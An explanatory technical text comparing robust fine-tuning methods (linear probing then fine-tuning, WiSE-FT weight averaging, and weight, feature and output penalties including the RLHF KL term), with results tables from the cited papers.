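However, training the output layer first did little to improve accuracy on unfamiliar text. Tomihari and Sato trained sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews and tested them on three other datasets. The training methods they tried included LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small corrections to them.

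| Accuracy (%) | Amazon (ID) | DynaSent | SemEval | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 |
| LoRA | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 |

LP-FT beat full fine-tuning by about a point on two of the shifted sets and lost slightly on SemEval. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Linear probing did worst everywhere, which suggests that the frozen features didn't suit the task very well. If so, there was less to gain from preserving them.

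A large head also makes a model overconfident. On RTE, the biggest gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 64 points after LP-FT and 53 after full fine-tuning. Tomihari and Sato reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points with temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the model's outputs by a constant. This doesn't change the predicted categories. They chose the constant using data from the same distribution as the test data, so it might not work as well on shifted data.

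### How long to train the head

If probing removed the error entirely, the features could never adapt to the new task. In *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) therefore tune the length of probing. They define the "average initial energy" as the average size of the error δ when fine-tuning begins, and show that the average feature movement is at most a constant times this energy. They acknowledge that the bound is loose and relies on approximations.

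In one experiment, they took a network pretrained on ImageNet, probed it for different lengths of time on STL and then fine-tuned it. Validation accuracy was highest when they stopped probing before the head had converged. They recommend trying several lengths, and probing for less time if the head already fits the training data almost perfectly.

Ren and colleagues also checked whether differently prepared networks ended up with compatible features. They fine-tuned seven copies of a small digit classifier, each after a different length of probing, then swapped the heads between copies. The copies with little or no probing worked badly with the others' heads. Among the copies with longer probing, swapping heads made almost no difference. Probing seems to keep features close to a common starting point. But they chose the best probing length by accuracy on the new task, and the best length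 for accuracy on shifted data could be longer.

### Corrupted images, confidence and shortcuts

Trivedi and colleagues tested LP-FT on a wider set of measures across CIFAR-10, DomainNet and Living-17. It ranked first on average for ID accuracy, OOD accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones. Full fine-tuning ranked higher on images deliberately altered to fool the model, and its confidence was better calibrated on OOD data. Linear probing was better calibrated on ID data.

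The averages combine very different results from individual datasets. On CIFAR-10, where the features had to change most, LP-FT was clearly worse than full fine-tuning at handling corrupted images and at detecting images unlike anything in the task. The table also includes the most successful of three changes that Trivedi and colleagues made to the probing step.

| CIFAR-10 | OOD accuracy (%) | Corrupted images (%) | Other corruptions (%) | Anomaly detection (0.5 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
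|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 87.5 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 1.00 |
| LP-FT | 86.8 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 0.65 |
| LP-FT, adversarial probing | 89.0 | 74.4 | 73.2 | 0.83 |

Adversarial probing finds the small change to an image's features that would most alter the prediction, and trains the head to give similar predictions with and without it. A second version changes the features to make the head as uncertain as possible. A third trains several heads, each using only some of the features, and averages their weights. All three are meant to keep the head from relying on a few simple cues, and they have to be used during probing, before the head learns to do so.

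Each domino image pairs a photograph with a digit. When the digit matched the category in 95% of the training images, LP-FT scored 84.2% on the test with random digits, 5 points above linear probing and far above full fine-tuning. When the digit always matched, it scored 75.5%, slightly below probing. The 5% of mismatched images apparently led fine-tuning to improve the features for the photographs. All three changes to probing raised LP-FT's accuracy with random digits by at least 2 points.

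On real images, the gains were noticeable on CIFAR-10, slight on DomainNet and close to zero on Living-17. The modified versions changed the features about as much as ordinary LP-FT did, so Trivedi and colleagues conclude that less distortion alone can't explain the gains.

### How LP-FT ranks in recent comparisons

Kumar and colleagues presented LP-FT as a simple remedy that followed from their theory, and did not expect it to remain the best method. More recent work has mostly treated it as a baseline to improve on. *One Last Attention for Your Vision-Language Model* (2025) compares it with other ways of fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, using five shifted test sets, and reports that its own method does better. Like LP-FT, that method has two steps. It trains an added component for five passes through the data, then updates all the parameters for five more.

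*Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) finds LP-FT "generally ineffective" in most of the cases it considers. It attributes this to the small amount of training data usually available for the new task. With so little data, updating the whole network often lowers accuracy even when the output layer has been trained first. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) compares its method with four other robust fine-tuning methods for CLIP but leaves LP-FT out. All three papers promote their own methods, so their comparisons are not neutral, but none of them suggests that LP-FT is still among the strongest options.

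### Language models that already have an output layer

The RoBERTa classifiers needed new heads, which started out random, but a language model that generates text already has a trained output layer. This layer scores every possible next word or piece of a word, and pretraining trains it together with the rest of the network. Supervised fine-tuning normally continues from there, so there is no random head of the kind LP-FT was designed to replace.

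Fine-tuning can still distort a model that starts with a good ready-made head, though the head can reduce the damage. CLIP's encoded captions, for example, provide such a head. Kumar and colleagues suggest fine-tuning from it and note that Wortsman and colleagues did so. Full fine-tuning still lowered the average accuracy of Wortsman and colleagues' model on the shifted test sets.

Applied literally to a language model, LP-FT would train the output layer alone before the rest of the network. That might achieve little, since the output layer already fits the model's features. In some models it would also change how the network represents its input, because the output layer shares its weights with the layer that encodes the input words.

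Reducing the error δ in other ways before training the whole network may be more useful. The analysis by Ren and colleagues applies to any kind of training target. For a language model, δ is the difference between the next word in the example and the model's predicted probabilities. Developers could reduce it by adding instructions to the prompt that make the desired answer likely, or by choosing example answers to which the model already assigns high probability. This is an extrapolation from classifiers, and a small initial error doesn't guarantee that the model will change little over a long training run.

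LP-FT carries over directly to reward models when developers build them by replacing a language model's output layer with a new head that gives a single score. Developers can first train that head on people's preferences with the language model frozen, then fine-tune both.

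## Why does averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights help?

Training the head first changes how fine-tuning begins. Another remedy leaves fine-tuning as it is and changes the model afterwards. Wortsman and colleagues call it WiSE-FT, for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. It has two steps:

1. Fine-tune the zero-shot model in the usual way. Its parameters change from θ₀ to θ₁.
2. Build a new model in which every parameter is a weighted average of its old and new values:

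θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

The mixing coefficient α runs from 0 (the zero-shot model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.30, α = 0.5 sets it to 0.25. The result is a single network of the original size, so running it takes no more compute than running either of the two models. Trying another α takes no further training.

For CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, the results were as follows.

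| α | ImageNet photographs (%) | Sketches (%) | Average of five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 60.9 | 73.4 |
| 0.2 | 83.2 | 64.3 | 76.7 |
| 0.35 | 85.7 | 65.0 | 77.4 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 64.7 | 76.9 |
| 0.65 | 87.1 | 63.6 | 75.5 |
| 0.8 | 86.9 | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 57.9 | 68.6 |

An equal average of the pretrained and fine-tuned weights gives a model that outperforms both originals, on photographs as well as on sketches. Wortsman and colleagues report gains of 4 to 6 points over prior work on the five shifted sets, with ImageNet accuracy up by 1.6 points.

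Averaging with α = 0.5 also improved on the fine-tuned model on six other shifts. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points on satellite images, 6.2 on wildlife photographs, 1.7 and 2.1 on two reproductions of CIFAR-10, and 9.0 and 23.2 on two sets of video frames. Accuracy on the reference data fell by at most 0.3 points and often rose. The satellite and wildlife gains are surprising because the zero-shot model scored below 30% on those shifts.

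Wortsman and colleagues varied the learning rate, the length of training and other fine-tuning settings, and tried a penalty for moving away from the zero-shot weights. Only methods that average weights reached the best combinations of accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift. One of these methods kept a running average of the weights throughout training.

### Why averaging doesn't break the network

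Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a network that performs much worse than either. For example, a small network can compute f(x) = x with two hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative. The first unit has input weight 1 and head weight 1, and handles positive x. The second has both weights equal to −1, and handles negative x. A second network with the same units in the opposite order computes the same function. But averaging the two networks sets all four weights to zero, so the resulting network outputs zero for every x.

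Nothing causes networks trained from separate random starts to put the same feature in the same place. Wortsman and colleagues cite earlier work by Frankle and colleagues in which averaging the weights of such networks produced a network that did no better than an untrained one.

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so most units probably keep their roles. Suppose fine-tuning raises the first unit's two weights from 1 to 1.2. For positive inputs, the output rises from x to 1.44x. Averaging the weights makes each one 1.1 and the output 1.21x, while averaging the two outputs would give 1.22x. The gap equals the product of the two weight changes, divided by four and multiplied by x, so it is tiny when the weights move only a little.

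Researchers call two networks linearly mode connected if the error stays low along the whole straight line between their parameters. Earlier experiments had found this for networks that shared the first part of their training, and for two fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model. Wortsman and colleagues found something similar between a pretrained model and its own fine-tuned version. On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, for every α,

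Acc(θ) ≥ (1 − α)·Acc(θ₀) + α·Acc(θ₁).

The right-hand side is the accuracy of picking one of the two models at random for each image, with probability α for the fine-tuned one. On sketches with α = 0.5, that would give 59.4%, whereas the averaged model scored 64.7%.

Linear mode connectivity explains why the averaged model still performs well, but not why it outperforms both the pretrained and fine-tuned models. One conjecture is that the averaged weights lie nearer the center of a basin of good solutions. Wortsman and colleagues leave open what shape this basin has and how errors on familiar data relate to errors on shifted data.

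### With a linear head, WiSE-FT averages the outputs

If fine-tuning changes only the head, the features g(x) are the same in both models and the average is easy to analyze. With zero-shot head W₀ and fine-tuned head W₁,

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α)·g(x)ᵀW₀ + α·g(x)ᵀW₁.

Averaging the heads gives the same scores as running both models and averaging their outputs, a long-established technique called ensembling. On sketches, the equal average of the zero-shot head and the head trained on photographs scored 63.0%, about 2 points above the better head alone. The features never changed, so this gain can't come from undoing feature distortion.

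Ensembles work when their members make different mistakes. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot head and the new head often disagreed, and that each was more confident where it was more accurate. They measured confidence as the gap between a model's highest and second-highest scores, which was larger for the zero-shot head on shifted data and for the new head on ImageNet. When the two disagree, the more confident one has more influence on the average. On every shifted set except ImageNetV2, the average agreed with the zero-shot head more often than with the new one when the two disagreed.

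### Choosing α

ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide for choosing α. It is 86.2% at both α = 0.4 and α = 1, but average accuracy on the shifted sets is 77.3% at α = 0.4 and 68.6% at α = 1. A developer who chose the α with the best ImageNet accuracy would pick a value between 0.6 and 0.7. Average accuracy on the shifted sets is 1.4 to 2.5 points lower there than at α = 0.35, where it is highest.

Choosing α well therefore requires either data from the shift or a guess. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. For two CLIP models, the average of ImageNet and shifted accuracy at this value was within 0.4 points of the average at the best fixed α. On individual test sets, the best α could be up to 2.4 points better than α = 0.5. The recommendation is a rule of thumb based largely on ImageNet and its variants, and other models may need a different value. For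 a vision model pretrained on many labelled images, Wortsman and colleagues highlight α = 0.8, which gained 2.2 points over the fine-tuned model on shifted data and stayed within 0.2 points of it on ImageNet.

### Mistakes that cancel

The averaged model sometimes classifies an image correctly when both original models get it wrong. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) found many such images in each of the five shifted ImageNet sets. It attributes this to the two models relying on different spurious features, which predict the label in training but not reliably elsewhere.

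Suppose in training photographs, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows are spotted and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model identifies the animal by its shape and background, and another by its shape and fur. Both models are then given a photograph of a brown dog on grass.

| Score | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
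| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The grass misleads one model and the brown fur misleads the other. In the average, each misleading cue counts half as much, while the shape still counts fully because both models use it.

Lin and colleagues turn this into a theory with three categories. Invariant features always indicate the correct category, and spurious features also do so during training. After the shift, each spurious feature keeps its link to the correct category with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it indicates one of the three categories at random, so it indicates each wrong category with probability p/3.

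In their small example, each model uses two invariant and three spurious features, and the two models have no features in common. Each feature adds one point to the category it indicates.

- A single model always gives the correct category at least two points. It is wrong if all three spurious features indicate the same wrong category. If two indicate one wrong category and the third indicates the other, the result is a tie.
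- The average has four invariant and six spurious features. A wrong category needs at least five of the six to win outright.

If ties go each way half the time, the error rate is 5p³/27 for a single model and 2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729 for the average. With p = 0.9, these are 13.5% and 2.7%. Lin and colleagues give p³/9 for the single model, which would be 8.1%, but the average still has a lower error rate.

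The theory assumes unlimited data, very little noise, and features that are orthogonal and equally strong. It also assumes that spurious features fail independently, and most of the benefit depends on this. Turning a photograph into a pencil sketch removes its color and much of its texture at once, so a model that relies on color and one that relies on texture could fail together. Averaging with a weak model can also lower accuracy, as in a larger example where one model used five invariant features and the other used none.

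Lin and colleagues tested the idea on images of digits with 32 colored patches, each a spurious clue to the digit. With p = 0.7, two networks trained from different random starts scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and averaging their outputs gave 78.6%. Averaging helped little when there was only one colored patch, because both networks had learned the same clue. These results support the theory for averaged outputs. The evidence that CLIP and its fine-tuned version use different features is weaker, since it comes from visualizing which parts of an image affect each model's answer.

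The theory also suggests why averaging weights can beat averaging outputs. A feature that both models use appears in both sets of feature weights and both heads. Averaging weights therefore gives it four times the influence of a feature that only one model uses, while averaging outputs gives it twice as much. The extra influence helps if the shared features are mostly the reliable ones.

If one model is much more confident than the other, it dominates the average and fewer errors cancel. Fine-tuned CLIP has this problem. On the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, its average confidence was over 70% but its accuracy was only 37%. Lin and colleagues reduced this overconfidence with label smoothing, which trains the model toward less than full certainty, and Mixup, which trains it on blends of two images and their labels. For a mid-sized CLIP model, using both before averaging raised average accuracy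 on the shifted sets from 63.0% to 64.9%, with almost no change on ImageNet. The gain could have come from the techniques improving the fine-tuned model itself, but dividing the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights by a constant before averaging brought nearly the same benefit, so confidence seems to matter.

### Averaging more models, or parts of models

Model soups extend the idea to several fine-tuned models. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes them as averaging the weights of models fine-tuned with different training settings. Other methods mix weights in different proportions for different parts of the network.

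Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, found that the activity related to a given ability in a language model is concentrated in a small set of channels, typically under 5%. Their method copies only the corresponding parameters from a model that has the ability to one that has lost it, then fine-tunes lightly so that the parts work together. In tests on mathematical and scientific reasoning in several languages, the method recovered forgotten abilities while preserving the others.

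### Abilities lost during RLHF

RLHF can make a language model worse at things it could do before, a loss called the alignment tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues measured it on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023). They first trained the model to follow instructions, then applied RLHF. In their main experiments, the model wrote several answers to each prompt and then trained on the one a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

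Lin and colleagues then averaged the weights from after RLHF with those of the instruction-tuned model from before it, not the base model. Averaging restores some abilities but gives up some reward, as do the alternatives, so they compared how much ability each method kept at a given reward. Averaging beat nearly all the others, including early stopping, penalties on weight changes, LoRA and training the model to imitate its earlier outputs. It also beat replaying pretraining data on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much replayed data as RLHF data.

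The effect depended on which layers Lin and colleagues averaged. They divided the model's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging only the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and the other abilities. They explain this with the theory of diverse features. Early layers compute basic features, such as representations of words, which are useful for both RLHF and translation. Later layers compute more specialized features, which are less useful for the other task.

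This led them to give each group its own α. They kept the average of the three values fixed and chose the combination with the highest reward. Using six or nine groups raised the reward but hurt reading comprehension, probably because the extra freedom let the method overfit to the reward.

They also tested the three-group version on two larger chat models, Zephyr-7B-β, which is built on Mistral-7B, and one built on Gemma-7B. GPT-4 judged how often each model's answers beat GPT-4's own.

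| | Win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Same, averaged | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| Same, averaged | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score improved, though mostly by little, and Lin and colleagues note that their method does not remove the tax completely.

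These experiments measure how much ability a model keeps and how well it answers ordinary requests. They don't test whether the behavior taught by RLHF carries over to unfamiliar situations, and the CLIP results are a poor guide to that. Zero-shot CLIP was better on sketches than the fine-tuned model, so moving the weights back toward it helped. A model from before RLHF may be better at translation but worse at refusing harmful requests, and averaging moves the RLHF model back toward it in both respects. In situations that RLHF did not cover, the result could depend on which of the two models behaves better there, which neither the reward nor the reading score would show.

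### Keeping a reasoning model's answers varied

Averaging can also help when both models come from the same fine-tuning run. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, studied models that can make several attempts at a mathematics problem. If a model solves a problem with probability ρ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

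Pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ.

During supervised fine-tuning, Pass@1 kept rising, but Pass@k for larger k soon began to fall. For example, suppose an early model solves each of two problems half the time, so its Pass@1 is 50% and its Pass@4 is 94%. A later model always solves one problem and solves the other 20% of the time. Its Pass@1 is higher, at 60%, but its Pass@4 is only 80%, because it keeps repeating the same wrong answer on the harder problem. Dang and colleagues found this loss of variety in the models' final answers, arithmetic steps and wording.

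Their remedy is to average the weights of the latest version of the model equally with those of a version saved after one pass through the data. They tested it mainly on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B. The averaged model had a higher Pass@1 than the latest version and a higher Pass@k than the early one. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, it did 5 to 7% better than the final fine-tuned Gemma model when a vote or a reward model chose among several attempts.

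Sampling more randomly also makes answers more varied, but it lowers the average accuracy of each attempt. Averaging the weights improved both variety and accuracy. The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching a higher Pass@1 with less data. Dang and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting with a choice among equally good strategies, that standard reinforcement learning does not restore variety a model has already lost, so it helps to preserve variety before reinforcement learning begins.

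Most of these tests used new problems of the same kind as the training data. In one exception, Dang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on general mathematics, science and coding questions and tested it on a 2024 competition. Averaging again raised both Pass@1 and Pass@k, though the competition has only 30 problems.

### Limits and recent results

The original method needs a pretrained model that can already do the task, because otherwise there is no zero-shot head to average with. Averaging also adds little to some other fine-tuning methods. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet while training it to match the pretrained model's features on images with some regions replaced. Averaging the resulting model with zero-shot CLIP hardly improved the trade-off between accuracy on familiar and shifted data. They suggest that their method produces an essentially different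 kind of model from ordinary fine-tuning. The method may also have already preserved much of what averaging would restore.

Several papers from 2026 use WiSE-FT as a baseline or a diagnostic. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to check whether the damage from fine-tuning is permanent. After a model was fine-tuned on 200 bird species, averaging its weights equally with the pretrained weights raised a score on held-out bird categories from 71.6 to 82.3, and the score on the training species from 91.1 to 91.5. So the fine-tuned model had not permanently lost much of its wider ability.

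*Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) adapts a model to find videos by time-sensitive details. Its method uses one loss term to teach the new skill and another to keep the old ones. At the same level of general search performance, the method did better on most measures than ordinary fine-tuning followed by averaging. The second term preserved the old skills about as well as averaging could, without the need to choose α, so the advantage came from learning the new skill better.

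Results were closer on a language model. *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned part of OPT-1.3b, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles and compared WiSE-FT with methods that restrict the directions in which weights can change during training. At equal forgetting, these methods learned slightly more than WiSE-FT on average, but with only three runs of each, the differences could easily be due to chance. α was also chosen using the evaluation data, so according to the paper, the comparison is between the best trade-offs each method can offer, not the ones a developer could pick in advance.

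## What does a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model protect?

Averaging pulls a model's weights back toward their pretrained values after fine-tuning. A penalty pulls the model back during fine-tuning, by adding a term to what training minimizes:

task loss + λ · (distance from the reference model)

The reference model is usually the pretrained model, though in RLHF it is usually a model that has already learned to follow instructions. A larger λ keeps the new model closer to the reference model. The distance can be between the two models' weights, features or outputs. For features and outputs, the developer must also choose the inputs on which to compare them.

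### Distance between weights

Ordinary weight decay pulls all weights toward zero, so in fine-tuning it pulls a network away from what it learned in pretraining. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, recommend a penalty called L2-SP, which pulls toward the starting point instead:

(α/2)‖w − w₀‖² + (β/2)‖v‖²

Here w denotes the weights the network shares with the pretrained model, and w₀ denotes their pretrained values. The new head v has no pretrained values, so it gets ordinary weight decay. The distance between w and w₀ doesn't depend on the network's inputs.

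Fine-tuning with L2-SP reached 85.1% accuracy on photographs of 120 dog breeds, compared with 81.4% with weight decay. Li and colleagues then restored each network's original classification head and retested it on ImageNet, where the pretrained model had scored 76.7%. Accuracy fell by 14.1 points with weight decay and by 4.7 points with L2-SP.

Some weights matter more than others to what a network already does. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, charges more for moving those weights:

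(α/2) Σⱼ Fⱼ(wⱼ − w₀ⱼ)²

The importance Fⱼ is the weight's Fisher information. Estimating it requires running the pretrained model on its original training inputs and averaging the squared gradient of the log-probability of each possible answer, weighted by that answer's probability. For small changes, ½ΣFⱼ(wⱼ − w₀ⱼ)² is roughly the KL divergence between the old and new outputs on those inputs, ignoring interactions between weights. So elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to the weights, but it aims to preserve outputs on the pretraining data. Most people who fine-tune CLIP do not have that data. In Li and colleagues' dog-breed test, the method reduced the drop in ImageNet accuracy from 4.7 points to 4.2 and did not improve accuracy on the new task.

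### How a penalty differs from averaging

Consider a single parameter θ with pretrained value θ₀, and suppose the fine-tuning data favor θ\*. Near θ\*, the task loss is approximately a(θ − θ\*)²/2, where a measures how strongly the data constrain the parameter. Adding the penalty λ(θ − θ₀)²/2 and setting the derivative to zero gives

θ = (aθ\* + λθ₀)/(a + λ).

Li and colleagues derive the same result for many parameters, with a separate value of *a* for each direction in which the loss curves. In this example, θ₀ = 0 and θ\* = 1.

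| | Penalty, λ = 1 | Averaging, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly constrained direction (a = 9) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Weakly constrained direction (a = 0.1) | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Remaining task loss | 0.09 | 1.14 |

The penalty allows the weight changes needed to fit the training data and prevents most of the changes that barely affect the fit. Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights equally halves both kinds of change, and the resulting model fits the training data much worse.

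This does not necessarily make the penalty the better method, because which directions count as strongly constrained depends only on the fine-tuning data. In the domino images, reading the digit was an easy way to reduce the training loss, so a penalty might do little to prevent the model from learning that shortcut. Averaging would weaken the shortcut along with everything else learned in fine-tuning.

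A short training run also has some of the same effect without a penalty, because gradient descent moves fastest in strongly constrained directions. In the example, by the time the strong direction reaches 0.9, the weak one has reached only about 0.03. An explicit penalty may then add little.

### A separate limit for each layer

A penalty can also be a hard limit. If a training step takes the weights further than a radius γ from their pretrained values, projection moves them straight back to distance γ. Some layers need to change more than others, so the trainable projected gradient method (TPGM) learns a separate radius for each layer during fine-tuning. Fast trainable projection (FTP) does the same with less computation.

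Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, argue that FTP is hard to control because the limits it learns can be too strict. Their alternative, selective projection decay (SPD), checks each layer at every step by computing

c = −gᵀ(w − w₀),

where g is the gradient of the task loss. If c is positive, moving further from the pretrained weights in the same direction would still reduce the loss, so SPD leaves the layer alone. If c is negative, SPD pulls it back. For example, suppose a layer is at distance 1.00 from its pretrained weights and a step takes it to 1.25. With λ = 1, SPD returns it to 1.00, and with λ = 2 to 0.75.

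*LARGO* (2025) brings learned radii to LoRA, so that they limit the small trained corrections instead of the full weights.

### Distance between features or outputs

Mukhoti and colleagues found that L2-SP caused less forgetting than the other existing methods they tested on CLIP, especially when it started from a probed head. They then replaced the distance between weights with a distance between features, in a method called LDIFS:

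λ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖²

Here x is a fine-tuning image, and φ and φ₀ are the features of the fine-tuned and pretrained models. LDIFS uses features from several layers because preserving only the last layer's features did little to prevent forgetting. Across ten fine-tuning tasks, it reduced forgetting more than L2-SP did, without lowering accuracy on the new task.

Output penalties compare the models' answers. When Wortsman and colleagues trained a new head for CLIP, one of the alternatives they tried was distillation, which trains partly on the correct label y and partly on the zero-shot model's answer:

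(1 − α)·ℓ(f(x), y) + α·ℓ(f(x), f₀(x))

CAR-FT, another method for CLIP, uses captions for different kinds of picture and penalizes KL(p₀(x)‖p(x)), where p₀ and p are the pretrained and new models' probabilities for those kinds. The penalty doesn't tie the new model to the old one's category predictions, so it can change its prediction about whether an image shows a lemon, but it should still classify the image as a sketch. Like LDIFS, both CLIP methods compute the distance on the fine-tuning images.

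### The KL penalty in RLHF

In RLHF, the model π usually trains to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x)),

where x is a training prompt, y is an answer the model samples, r is the reward model's score and π_ref is the reference model. Without the second term, the model could drift toward strange text that happens to score highly. The best possible policy has a simple form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1.

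Suppose the model that refuses a certain prompt half the time gets a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for any other answer. With β = 0.455, the odds of refusing rise from 1 to 9, so the trained model refuses 90% of the time. The divergence is then 0.37, as in the earlier calculation. Doubling β limits refusals to 75%.

The direction of the divergence affects what the penalty protects. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and the new model always gives one of them, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the new model always gives an answer that the reference model gives one time in a million, the divergence is about 13.8. The penalty therefore strongly discourages answers that are unlikely under the reference model, but only mildly discourages a loss of variety.

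### What each distance can miss

A small change in weights can change behavior a lot, and a large one can leave it the same. If the head multiplies a feature by 100, moving that feature's input weight by 0.01 changes the output as much as moving it by 1 would with a head weight of 1. Swapping the units in the two-unit network that computes f(x) = x changes each of the four weights by 2 and leaves every output the same.

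Tian and colleagues' experiments show the same problem in practice. They fine-tuned CLIP on the clip-art images in DomainNet with L2-SP and with SPD, at many penalty strengths. In one pair of runs, both methods ended at a distance of 0.34 from the pretrained weights, but L2-SP reached 41.1% accuracy on other styles and SPD reached 45.3%, so it mattered which weights had moved as well as how far. Among the SPD runs, those that ended closer to the pretrained weights tended to be more accurate on other styles (the correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.96).

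An output penalty has a different weakness, because it compares outputs only on the inputs where it is computed. In the two-dimensional example of feature distortion, linear probing and full fine-tuning both gave an output of 1 on the training input (1, 0), so comparing outputs there wouldn't distinguish them. On (0, 1), they gave 1 and 0.62 respectively. Their features differed even on the training input, at 0.71 and 1.13. A feature penalty of any strength would have led to the right answer here, because the pretrained features with v = 1.414 make both the training error and the penalty zero.

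A real network uses the same weights for every input, so constraining the model on some inputs can also preserve its behavior on others. LDIFS penalizes changes in features only on the new task's images, but it reduced forgetting on unrelated datasets. This isn't guaranteed, so in RLHF we can't infer from a low KL divergence on the training prompts how the model now answers different kinds of requests.

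Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, try to cover more inputs by distorting the training images. Their method, FRR-FT, penalizes

(1/N) Σᵢ |f(x̃ᵢ) − f₀(x̃ᵢ)|²,

where x̃ᵢ is a distorted copy of image i. They call this a distance in function space, as opposed to one between weights, features or raw scores. It is still an output penalty, and the main change is in the inputs. Distorted photographs are also a limited substitute for sketches or for whatever else the model will meet.

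### Penalties compared with averaging

When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned all of CLIP, a weight penalty did worse than WiSE-FT. They also tried penalties with strengths from 10⁻⁸ to 500 when training only the head. The weight penalty usually did slightly worse than distillation, and WiSE-FT did at least as well as the alternatives that took more computation.

Tian and colleagues' results for a mid-sized CLIP model show how large the gap can be.

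| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | Average of four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 67.7 | 48.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.7 | 46.0 |
| L2-SP | 83.4 | 46.1 |
| FTP | 84.2 | 49.7 |
| SPD | 84.2 | 50.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 80.9 | 55.8 |
| SPD, then averaging | 81.7 | 56.5 |

(Tian and colleagues print averages of 47.0 for full fine-tuning and 55.6 for WiSE-FT, but their scores on the four sets average 46.0 and 55.8.)

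L2-SP made almost no difference here. SPD improved accuracy on both ImageNet and shifted data. Averaging gained more than twice as much as SPD on shifted data but lost about 3 points on ImageNet. Averaging also improved the SPD model, so the two methods can be usefully combined.

L2-SP did much better when Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a small network to label every part of a photograph and tested it on foggy, blurred, noisy and brightened copies. It scored an average of 56.7 on the altered images, compared with 44.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. TPGM scored 57.0, FTP 58.5 and SPD 60.1. All four also improved the score on clean images by at least 6 points, so ordinary fine-tuning had probably been overfitting.

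Yuan and colleagues compared the different distances on three CLIP models. Each cell gives accuracy on ImageNet, then the average on four shifted sets.

| Accuracy (%) | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.3 / 49.8 | 68.3 / 59.4 | 59.8 / 43.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 76.2 / 45.4 | 81.3 / 54.1 | 76.2 / 41.6 |
| L2-SP (weights) | 77.6 / 47.5 | 75.5 / 62.4 | 64.4 / 42.4 |
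| LDIFS (features) | 77.3 / 50.1 | 81.4 / 60.5 | 76.4 / 41.7 |
| CAR-FT (outputs) | 77.6 / 48.3 | 82.7 / 59.3 | 76.6 / 43.4 |
| Lipsum-FT (outputs) | 76.3 / 45.3 | 81.4 / 54.6 | 76.0 / 41.8 |
| FRR-FT (outputs, distorted images) | 79.0 / 52.2 | 83.3 / 63.0 | 76.9 / 46.3 |

Among the older methods, the one that did best on shifted data penalized changes in features for the first model, in weights for the second and in outputs for the third. Lipsum-FT, which uses Nam and colleagues' random-text measure as a penalty, made little difference on any of the three models.

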